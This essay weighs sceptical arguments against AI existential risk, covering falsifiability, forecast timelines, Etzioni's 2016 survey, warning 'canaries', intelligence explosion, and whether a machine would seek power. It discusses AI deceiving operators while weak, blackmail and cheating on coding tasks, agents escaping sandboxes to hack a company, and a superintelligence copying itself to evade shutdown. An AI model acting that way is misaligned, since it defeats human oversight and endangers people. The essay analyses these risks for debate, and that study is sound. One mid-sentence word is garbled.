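The claim that superintelligence will kill everyone whenever somebody builds it sets no date, so no number of uneventful years can prove it false. By contrast, according to Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Yudkowsky once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which proved false when the year passed.

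This objection is weaker than it may appear. Suppose a chemist warns that the liquid in a bottle is fatal to drink. The bottle can sit on a shelf for a century without casting doubt on her warning, because she never predicted when anyone would drink from it. She would be wrong if someone drank it and survived. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if someone built superintelligence and humanity survived. However, the chemist can analyse a sample first, whereas nobody can safely carry out the decisive test of the claim about superintelligence, and if the claim is true, nobody will survive the test to record the result.

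A much better objection is that the theory makes no predictions about weaker systems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions that researchers can check on earlier AI, rather than for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They say the book offers no such predictions. Their request is fair, though they are hardly neutral. They write from the AI company Mechanize, and open the essay by saying that critics accuse their work of threatening the world.

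Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training. They wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, caught these systems plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a friendly answer is not much evidence of what is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning would justify suspicion of anybody. They argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be absurd to believe this without specific evidence.

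The cookie example is not quite fair, because nobody has trained the colleague to bring cookies regardless of his motives. Still, Barnett and colleagues have found a real problem in how the book uses evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI misbehaviour, including blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, as exactly what one would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues consider the same behaviour distinctly human. If bad behaviour counts in favour of the theory, good behaviour must count against it to some extent.

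Misbehaviour and good behaviour in a test don't have to count equally as evidence. Suppose a test catches misbehaviour 20% of the time if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and 10% of the time if they are wrong. Catching it doubles the odds that they are right, while a clean result reduces those odds by only about a ninth (80% divided by 90% is 0.89). But ten independent clean results would reduce them by more than two-thirds. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that good behaviour is almost equally likely either way. The pi machine shows why that might be true, since it cooperates while it is weak. But the more they rely on this argument, the less anyone can learn from present systems, and the more their confidence has to rest on theory.

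Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review from September 2025, makes a similar complaint from inside the community that worries about superintelligence. She calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book treats it as a sign of danger that developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it by hand. But in 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that people would design AI by hand, he already thought it would end up with alien values. If he would have reached the same conclusion either way, the method of building AI can't be much of a reason for it. Collier also notes that Yudkowsky expected AI to pass almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has stayed between the two for quite some time.

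Other predictions did better. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that in about 2008 he thought Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". He has since changed his mind, partly because AI systems have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and found ways to cheat on their evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned. He also credits Yudkowsky with foreseeing that AI companies would race each other and abandon their safety commitments. So the theory did make some correct predictions about earlier systems. But lying to people is still far from killing everyone on Earth, and Aaronson still doubts that goals and abilities are independent in the sense that will matter in practice.

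The demand for falsifiable claims also applies to optimists. A commenter under Aaronson's post complained that nobody could yet make an immediately falsifiable statement about AGI. When another commenter asked for the scientific reason why future AI can't kill everyone, the first replied that this was not a scientific question. If so, a confident claim that superintelligence will be safe is no more scientific than a claim that it will be dangerous.

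### Whether people who can't predict the date can predict the outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't say when superintelligence will arrive, but they write that they know smarter-than-human AI is lethally dangerous. These claims don't contradict each other, since people can be sure that a leaking boat will sink without knowing when. But people are sure about the boat because they have seen many boats sink and understand why, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. A sceptic might therefore reasonably ask why anyone should trust Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger if they can't predict the date.

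Szilard is a less helpful example than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. By 1939, physicists had split uranium atoms in the laboratory and measured the energy released, so he had evidence about the process he was warning of. He also made a more modest claim, that such a weapon might be possible and would matter enormously. Predicting what governments would do with it would have been much harder. The claim that everyone will die is closer to that kind of prediction, because it depends on the machine's goals, its abilities, and how people respond.

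The record of failed forecasts is a problem for them too. They point out that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. This is good evidence that a capability that seems distant can arrive suddenly. But people who have repeatedly misjudged how AI would develop have some reason to doubt their predictions about what it will do next, including Yudkowsky, who was highly sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted that he was wrong. Still, as Shariatmadari rightly points out, somebody can be overconfident and inconsistent and still be right, and people have every incentive to disbelieve a prediction of their own deaths.

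Collier also argues that the outcome is easy to predict only if AI goes very quickly from less intelligent than people to far more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity will get only one try at aligning superintelligence, because methods developed on weak systems will have to work the first time on one that could kill everyone. Collier replies that researchers will have more than one chance if AI improves gradually. Barnett and colleagues agree. They expect AI to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft today, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and in which people can notice problems and correct them.

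Yudkowsky denies that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. In the book's online material, he and Soares compare AI to dragons that people try to enslave. They argue that it makes little difference how quickly the dragons grow up, because mature dragons will roast their masters. This answer is reasonable if the dragons hide their intentions throughout, as the pi machine might, but poor if people can use the years of growth to find out what the dragons want and change it. The two sides disagree about whether people could do this. So someone who ignores the date of arrival may still need a forecast of how quickly AI will improve once it becomes dangerous.

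This damages the claim of near-certainty much more than the claim of a serious risk. Jakub Kraus (2025) titled his review for Lawfare *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. That criticism would be fatal to the claim that disaster is easy to predict, but not to Bostrom's book, whose preface concedes that many of its points are probably wrong. Bostrom thought the alternative views were substantially worse, including the common assumption that people could safely ignore superintelligence for the time being. Someone who can't predict the outcome has no grounds for assuming it will be good. Aaronson is much less confident of disaster than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he thinks even readers who agree with only a quarter of what the pair write will want governments to be more cautious about AI.

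## The view that the danger is too far off to matter now

Other people accept that superintelligence could be dangerous one day but think that day is too far off to matter now. This was a very common response to warnings about AI in the mid-2010s. Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed nine of his own replies to critics of these warnings and labelled six of them as partly about timelines (Muehlhauser 2015, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*).

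The best-known version of this view comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared preventing AI from turning evil to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He granted that Mars might have a serious overpopulation problem in hundreds of years, if people have colonised it, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. But he didn't know how anyone could work productively on preventing evil AI today.

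In that interview, Ng concluded from the distance only that work on the danger is premature, not that AI is safe. He went further on the question site Quora, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He repeated the comparison there but added that he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, and that leaders were wasting resources on "a phantom". Yet his comparison implies that the danger is a real problem for later generations.

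A long wait doesn't make a danger smaller, so anyone who thinks the wait justifies doing nothing needs another premise. The three reasonable candidates are that distant harms deserve less weight, that useful safety work is impossible until people know what the technology looks like, and that clear warnings will come early enough to act on. In a public argument in 2016, one side tried to make the case without using any of these premises.

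### The 2016 survey and the reply to it

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know what leading researchers thought of Bostrom's warnings. In March 2016, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, 80 of whom answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we" would achieve it.

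| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the 54 Fellows who expected superintelligence after that as seeing no threat.

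One of the 54 was Stuart Russell, who had been warning about superintelligence for years. He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from the answers whether experts thought it was dangerous. They added that he could equally have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also have been a stretch, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

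Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but it doesn't show that half of them feared extinction, because the 15% covers both outcomes and only the second is an existential catastrophe. Dafoe and Russell also noted that the two surveys hardly differed on dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents thought it would take over 25 years for human-level AI to become 50% likely, and Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to later dates.

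Dafoe was not neutral, since he was a research associate at Bostrom's institute, FHI, which mentioned this when it announced the reply. But the objection is correct, because Russell's answer to the survey shows that a person can expect to wait more than 25 years and still be worried.

Etzioni responded on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides agreed that scientists should assess the risk using data, which had been the point of his article, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details, but "time will tell". He didn't explain why a survey about AI timelines should count as data on the risk.

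Etzioni's view was milder than the headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. So, like Ng in his interview, he mostly concluded that people could wait because the danger was far off. The Fellows may also have been good judges of the date. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026.

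### Whether distant harms deserve less weight

AI already does harm, and people with limited money and attention might sensibly choose to help those it is hurting now. Ng worried about workers losing their jobs, and Etzioni about biased software in criminal sentencing and credit scoring. Economists also discount future costs, partly because later generations will probably be richer and know more. If an AI disaster is centuries away, the people alive then may be much better placed to prevent it.

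How much this matters depends on how long the wait is. Suppose we discount future deaths by 3% a year. Many philosophers would reject this, since they see no reason why a later death should matter less. At that rate, the deaths of eight billion people 500 years from now would count the same as about 3,000 deaths today. The same deaths would count as about 420 million if they were 100 years away, and almost four billion if they were 25 years away. Discounting gives someone who is sure of Ng's dates a strong reason to set the danger aside, but it gives only a weak reason to someone who merely thinks superintelligence is more than 25 years away.

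The argument from discounting also works badly for someone who is unsure when the disaster would come. If there is a 95% chance that it would come in 500 years and a 5% chance that it would come in 25, the earlier date accounts for practically all of the discounted harm.

Etzioni would probably dislike this calculation. In a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full with objections, he called it silly to plan for very unlikely events just because the stakes are enormous. He compared such planning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the loss from being wrong is infinite. He wrote that infinite losses can justify anything, since one could also imagine a God who sends Christians to hell. This is a fair criticism of arguments that use infinite losses and tiny probabilities. But *Response to Oren Etzioni* points out that people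 wear seatbelts, and says the chance of a car accident today is much lower than the chance of human-level AI arriving soon.

Dafoe and Russell similarly argued that if a danger more than 25 years away deserved no attention, people should have ignored global warming as well. The comparison shows that distance alone is not a good reason to dismiss a danger, but it doesn't establish that people should start work on AI safety now. Climate scientists know what causes warming, and every tonne of carbon dioxide that people avoid emitting today helps. A sceptic can value future generations as much as the present one and still say that nobody yet knows what would help them against superintelligence.

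### Whether safety work can start before the technology exists

The computer scientist Michael Littman said in a 2015 interview, quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), that designing specific protections against AGI is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. He had no objection to raising awareness or exploring possibilities. According to Kaufman's *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he thinks that people will probably build machines as smart as humans eventually, but that such machines are very far off, both in years and in how much conceptual work remains. He argues that safety engineers need to know what they are making safe, and he doesn't infer from the distance that human-level machines would be safe.

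This has some historical support. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected AI to be designed by hand, with programmers writing its goals line by line, and a safety method for that kind of AI would have been little use for today's trained systems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that safety researchers have published a great deal, but this is a weak reply because a large body of research can still turn out to be useless.

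They quote a better reply to Ng's comparison, which is that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending huge sums to make AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without any thought about what people would breathe there. Engineers could start on that problem before anyone had designed the spaceship, because they know that people need oxygen, but the design of an airbag depends on the car. Some safety questions, such as how to tell whether a machine is deceiving its operators, can probably be studied now, while others have to wait until the details of the AI are known.

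Some early work may also be useful because the approach to building AGI is not yet settled. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* pointed out that researchers are pursuing several paths to AGI, and that it would help to know which is likely to lead to a system people can control. That knowledge is much less useful after companies have committed to one path.

Littman's argument was a reason to wait only until there was something to study. Researchers can now experiment on AI systems that hundreds of millions of people use, which they couldn't do in 2015. Anyone who still makes the argument has to add that these systems are too unlike superintelligence to teach us much about it.

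### Whether there will be warnings and time to act

Etzioni's article of 2020 makes the best case for waiting. Miners once took canaries underground because the birds would collapse before the gas was strong enough to kill a person. Etzioni proposed watching for similar signs in AI. Victories at games such as Go don't count, because human engineers do most of the work of framing the problem. Passing a full Turing test, in which people can't tell a computer from a human in conversation, doesn't count either, because by then human-level AI would already be here. He suggested four earlier signs:

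1. AI formulates its own learning problems, as a teenager does when she decides to learn to drive, takes lessons and practises parking.
2. Cars drive themselves as well as people do.
3. AI does the whole of a doctor's job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues, rather than just reading scans.
4. AI passes limited versions of the Turing test, such as holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

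Etzioni thought none of his "canaries", the warning signs of human-level AI, was close to being triggered. Once one was, there would still be "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. If he was right, people could deal with today's problems first without losing anything. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the essay, adds a point that could support his view: companies would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before driverless cars and AI doctors were practical. The notes leave open whether those solutions would work for AGI.

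The main objection is that waiting for a warning is safe only if the warning comes early enough to leave time for a solution. Suppose alignment takes 15 years and the warning comes ten years before superintelligence. People who wait for the warning will be five years late, whether superintelligence arrives in 2035 or in 2135. If they knew it was coming in 2135, they could wait until 2120 to start, but they don't know, so they would have to start before any warning came. If alignment takes only five years, Etzioni is right and an early start gains little. He didn't estimate how long alignment would take or how much warning there would be. His confidence seems to come from thinking that off-switches are easy to design, which Russell disputes.

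*Response to Oren Etzioni* illustrates the objection with a pandemic. By the same reasoning, a government could cut its disease-control agency's budget and restore it when a local outbreak began to spread, since a local outbreak always comes before a pandemic. The example shows that even a reliable warning doesn't replace preparation. But someone who agrees with Littman will say that AI researchers don't know what to prepare, whereas health officials roughly do because pandemics have happened many times.

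By Etzioni's own standard, the fourth canary died around the end of 2022. He had told Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, that his trophy wouldn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not work out what "it" meant. Chatbots have handled such sentences easily for several years, and they can discuss almost any topic at length. If AGI arrived in 2029, Kokotajlo's median, the canary would have given six or seven years of warning. If it arrived in 2034, Alexander's median, the warning would have been eleven or twelve years. Whether either is ample depends on how hard alignment is.

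People who disagree about AI can easily disagree about whether a milestone has passed, as they do with the second canary, self-driving cars. On 22 November 2026, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, remarked that there were still no "level-5" cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that self-driving cars were already taking paying passengers and drove better than people.

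Better-chosen milestones might help. To help governments anticipate changes in AI, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) propose in *Artificial Canaries* that groups of experts diagram which advances would lead to which others, then use the diagrams to choose which to watch. Canaries are useful for this purpose even if Etzioni was wrong to think people could wait for them.

Dafoe and Russell doubted that experts would see a breakthrough coming. On 11 September 1933, Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that even the best expert can be confidently wrong about what is possible. But experts have also dismissed many inventions that never arrived, and people don't retell those stories. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that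 superintelligence is near or that it would be dangerous.

The story is also less of a problem for Etzioni than for Rutherford. The first nuclear test came in 1945, almost 12 years after Szilard's idea. People who understood the idea had years of warning, but they spent much of that time building the weapon rather than agreeing on how to control it.

### Long timelines in late 2026

Ng's "hundreds of years" would be an unusual forecast now. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Metaculus medians in which the expected wait for general AI fell from 28 years in 2021 to ten in 2023. The Metaculus forecasters may have overreacted to recent progress, but anyone who made a 28-year plan in 2021 would have had reason to shorten it by 2023.

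Some people in the industry now think superintelligence is here or arriving. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, working with the company's AI model Claude. Elon Musk replied that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote more cautiously that it "is arriving" and that future models could automate AI research. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* noted that nobody had yet verified the proof.

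LeCun is probably the most prominent person who disagrees. In Dina (2026), *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argues that large language models are useful but will never reach real intelligence, because they learn from text rather than from the physical world. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report, gives his arithmetic. A large model trains on nearly all the public text on the internet, which is up to 30 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, since the child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second.

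The comparison doesn't prove much. Children who are blind from birth receive none of that visual data and still develop human intelligence. Developers also train their models on more than text. Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, AI may not need to understand it very well to speed up its own development. At an event in Seoul in October, he said that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software (reported in Korean by 박, 2026, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Mathematics and software are two of the main skills that AI research requires.

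LeCun's case that AI is safe depends only partly on the danger being far off. He said in Seoul that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, which is a claim about the present. His other arguments don't require superhuman AI to be distant. He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over, and that with proper safety standards, building AI is safer than building a jet. He also thinks AI would have no wish to dominate people. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, heответ explains why OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He blames badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and calls such incidents "totally preventable". He can hardly be relying on a long wait, since he has raised a reported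 $1 billion to build the kind of AI that he thinks can understand the world.

His technical view might even be a reason for more concern. If language models are a dead end, much of the safety research on them may not apply to whatever replaces them, and researchers would have less of a head start than they think. Littman's argument about airbags would then become relevant again.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of exaggerated claims about language models, does not argue that AI is safe because the danger is far off. In September 2026, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, told readers they needn't worry about that scenario. But he also wrote that AI was already causing harm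 and carried many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world had made things worse. Less than a month later, he said that AI would cost lives and that governments should not leave companies to regulate themselves, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

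## The view that there is no such danger at any date

Some people would not expect a catastrophe even if a company announced AGI tomorrow. They think that intelligence cannot give a machine enough power to cause one, or that a powerful machine would have no reason to harm people. If either claim is right, news of AI progress is no reason to fear a catastrophe. But sceptics who are unworried because they think AGI is far off have to reconsider whenever its expected arrival moves closer.

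### Whether machines can become far more intelligent than people

The standard risk case begins with the claim that people can build AI far more capable than themselves. In the most dramatic version, AI does most of the building. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that no such explosion is possible.

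Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. On his view, an animal's intelligence is specialized for being that kind of animal, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would last more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence and can't learn to speak later. If intelligence depends this much on a body and a culture, a better artificial brain might not achieve much by itself.

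Yudkowsky answered for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that the theorem covers every possible universe, including universes without any patterns to learn. In the actual universe, the past is a guide to the future, and some ways of learning from it work on many more problems than others. He illustrates this with methods for predicting a coin. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. A more general method, Laplace's rule, learns from the flips so far:

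Chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Here M is the number of heads so far and N is the number of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about 67%. It soon does almost as well as the fixed method on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if a coin kept landing heads, tails, tails in that order, the rule's estimate would approach a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person would spot the pattern and predict every flip. People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule but not perfectly general, and the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than people.

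The point about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky argues that children have always had company, so evolution never had to produce ones who could manage without it, and their dependence doesn't show that a machine would need the same. He compares two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo started from a vast record of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero used none of them and took three days to teach itself to play far better than any human. However, Go has fixed rules and a program can play against itself any number of times, while nobody can find out whether a drug works that way.

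This is close to Chollet's other main argument. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that self-improvement is real but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Suppose an AI research project takes ten months, eight for thinking and programming and two for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times faster, the project still takes a little over two months. That nearly fivefold speedup would be extraordinary, but speeding up the thinking and programming further would make hardly any difference. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad adds that good ideas tend to become harder to find, so each improvement may take more research than the last.

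These are good reasons to doubt that AI would far surpass human abilities very quickly, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it ever would, since a process with bottlenecks can still advance far.

Other sceptics doubt that "far more intelligent than people" means anything. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibility that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, that don't add up to a single total. In that case a machine could beat people at many tasks without being more intelligent overall. They reply with Bostrom's example of a being that has the same thoughts as a human but a trillion times faster. The standard case for existential risk also doesn't need a total. Carlsmith's version requires only that machines outperform people at the tasks that bring power, even if they are worse at others.

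### Whether people could stop a superintelligent machine

Someone can accept that superintelligence is possible and still doubt that it could defeat humanity. That doubt challenges two later steps of the standard case, that misaligned AI would have the means to take power and that society would fail to prevent it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues approach the question by identifying three ways one species has driven another to extinction: competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming it, and changing its environment.

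Richards and colleagues argue that none of these applies to present AI. People supply its electricity and chips, so it isn't competing for them. It can't hunt anyone unless governments give it control of weapons. Its carbon emissions are small compared with those of construction and transport, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligence would presumably understand that it needed people, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen, and would try to keep them alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran automatically. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they think each major stage would be a natural point for people to intervene.

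This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine could exterminate humanity the day after becoming superintelligent. It is weaker against the idea of a machine that, like Bostrom's pi machine, cooperates only for as long as it needs to. Companies also want to automate mines, factories and warehouses for ordinary commercial reasons. Each stage would probably look like economic progress, so people might pass a checkpoint without recognising it as one.

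One of the essay's own examples counts against its conclusion. Richards and colleagues observe that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction, in which many of the lost species were more intelligent than plants. They use this to show that superior intelligence does not decide which species survives. That is right, but the example also shows that something can wipe out other species without hunting them or wanting anything.

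Swoboda and colleagues call this line of reasoning the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, one of three popular arguments they reconstruct and assess. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave its shortest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer is simple: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice if computers were trying to exterminate them, and then turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of what people might do with it.

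Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are nearly worthless. A superintelligent machine could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks that nobody had given it access to, and keep copies of itself in many places in case somebody switched one off. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build the machine, more promising. But it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and all agree not to build it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and not one leading laboratory did so. (Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the institute.)

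The first half of this reply assumes a little too much. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and then treat it as able to succeed at whatever it tries. But being much better than people at persuasion doesn't mean being able to persuade anyone of anything. A chess grandmaster is far better than a beginner but will still lose to one if she starts with only a king and pawns.

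Nobody can list everything a more intelligent opponent might do. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. So if a sceptic finds that every route to disaster she can think of is blocked, she has some evidence that people are safe, but less than she would have if the opponent were human.

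### Whether a machine would want power

LeCun and Pinker also deny that a machine with goals that conflict with people's would have a reason to take power from them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador trace the human wish to dominate to our evolution from social animals that competed for food, mates and status, a history machines do not share. Pinker argues similarly in *Enlightenment Now* that being intelligent is different from wanting something. He says humans happen to combine intelligence with ambition because natural selection is a competition, but an engineer has no need to put ambition into a machine.

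This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and immediately wants to rule the world, but it doesn't address Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates pi. That machine has no instinct for dominance and gathers power only because power helps with the calculation.

LeCun and Pinker therefore need a further argument against instrumental convergence, and several philosophers have recently tried to provide one. They generally object that people who worry about AI infer a frightening claim from a modest one that doesn't support it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise argues that Bostrom's arguments show that hostile AI is possible in theory, but that people use the orthogonality thesis as though it showed that hostile AI was likely.

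Instrumental convergence can mean the modest claim that power is useful for many goals, or the frightening claim that, for many goals, taking power is the best plan even if it destroys humanity. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he would always do better with more. Countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, but we don't normally conclude that a powerful country will exterminate everybody else.

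Suppose an AI can achieve 99% of what it wants by cooperating with people. If it tries to seize power, it has a 90% chance of achieving everything and a 10% chance that people shut it down and it achieves nothing. On average, the attempt would get it 90% of what it wants, so it does better by cooperating, even though power would be useful to it. In Bostrom's example, the machine wants an unlimited number of digits, so cooperation never gets it close to what it wants. The frightening conclusion therefore depends on how much the machine wants and how easily it can get that by cooperating.

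In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but found no general tendency to acquire resources or preserve itself. He concluded that this gives only weak support to the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the mathematical results others had offered as evidence of power-seeking don't establish that AI is likely to disempower humanity.

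In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept much of this. They say they never claimed that alignment would almost certainly fail, only that it is wrong to be 90% confident of success. But they give two reasons why the comparison with countries is too reassuring. First, countries are at peace partly because each could do serious damage to the others, and people may have no way to deter a machine vastly more powerful than they are. In the example above, the AI cooperates because it has a 10% chance of losing. If that chance fell below 1%, seizing power would become the better plan, even with the same goals. Second, they are considering a period of thousands of years, over which even countries run a serious risk of causing a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

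Cappelen and colleagues also argue that instrumental convergence is more worrying if people treat AI systems badly. Companies might constantly destroy them to make way for better ones, and take the product of their work. A system that has goals and expects people to frustrate them has more reason to seek power than the randomly chosen agent in Gallow's analysis. Cappelen and colleagues suggest estimating the danger in three stages: the chance that an AI seeks power and self-preservation, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance that catastrophe follows if both are true. They don't give figures, but chances of 80%, 50% and 20%, for example, would multiply to 8%, which makes catastrophe far from certain but is still a concern.

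### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises of what they take to be the standard argument that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, but deny that the conclusion follows. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

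Müller and Cannon say that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. When people predict that superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind humans have but much more of it. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. If the word has two meanings, the premises don't connect, and the argument is invalid.

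The argument could use one meaning of intelligence throughout, but either meaning makes part of it doubtful. If intelligence is general, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, since people can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. The loss of control becomes doubtful if intelligence is only instrumental. Programs already play Go far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they take only the board into account. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can step back from the game and think of bribery could not also ask whether some things matter more than winning.

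Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the machine could ask this question and still keep its goal. He imagines a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't change.

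There are exceptions, but they don't have to involve moral insight. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it could find, but promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine agreed to care about ecosystems. The machine would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

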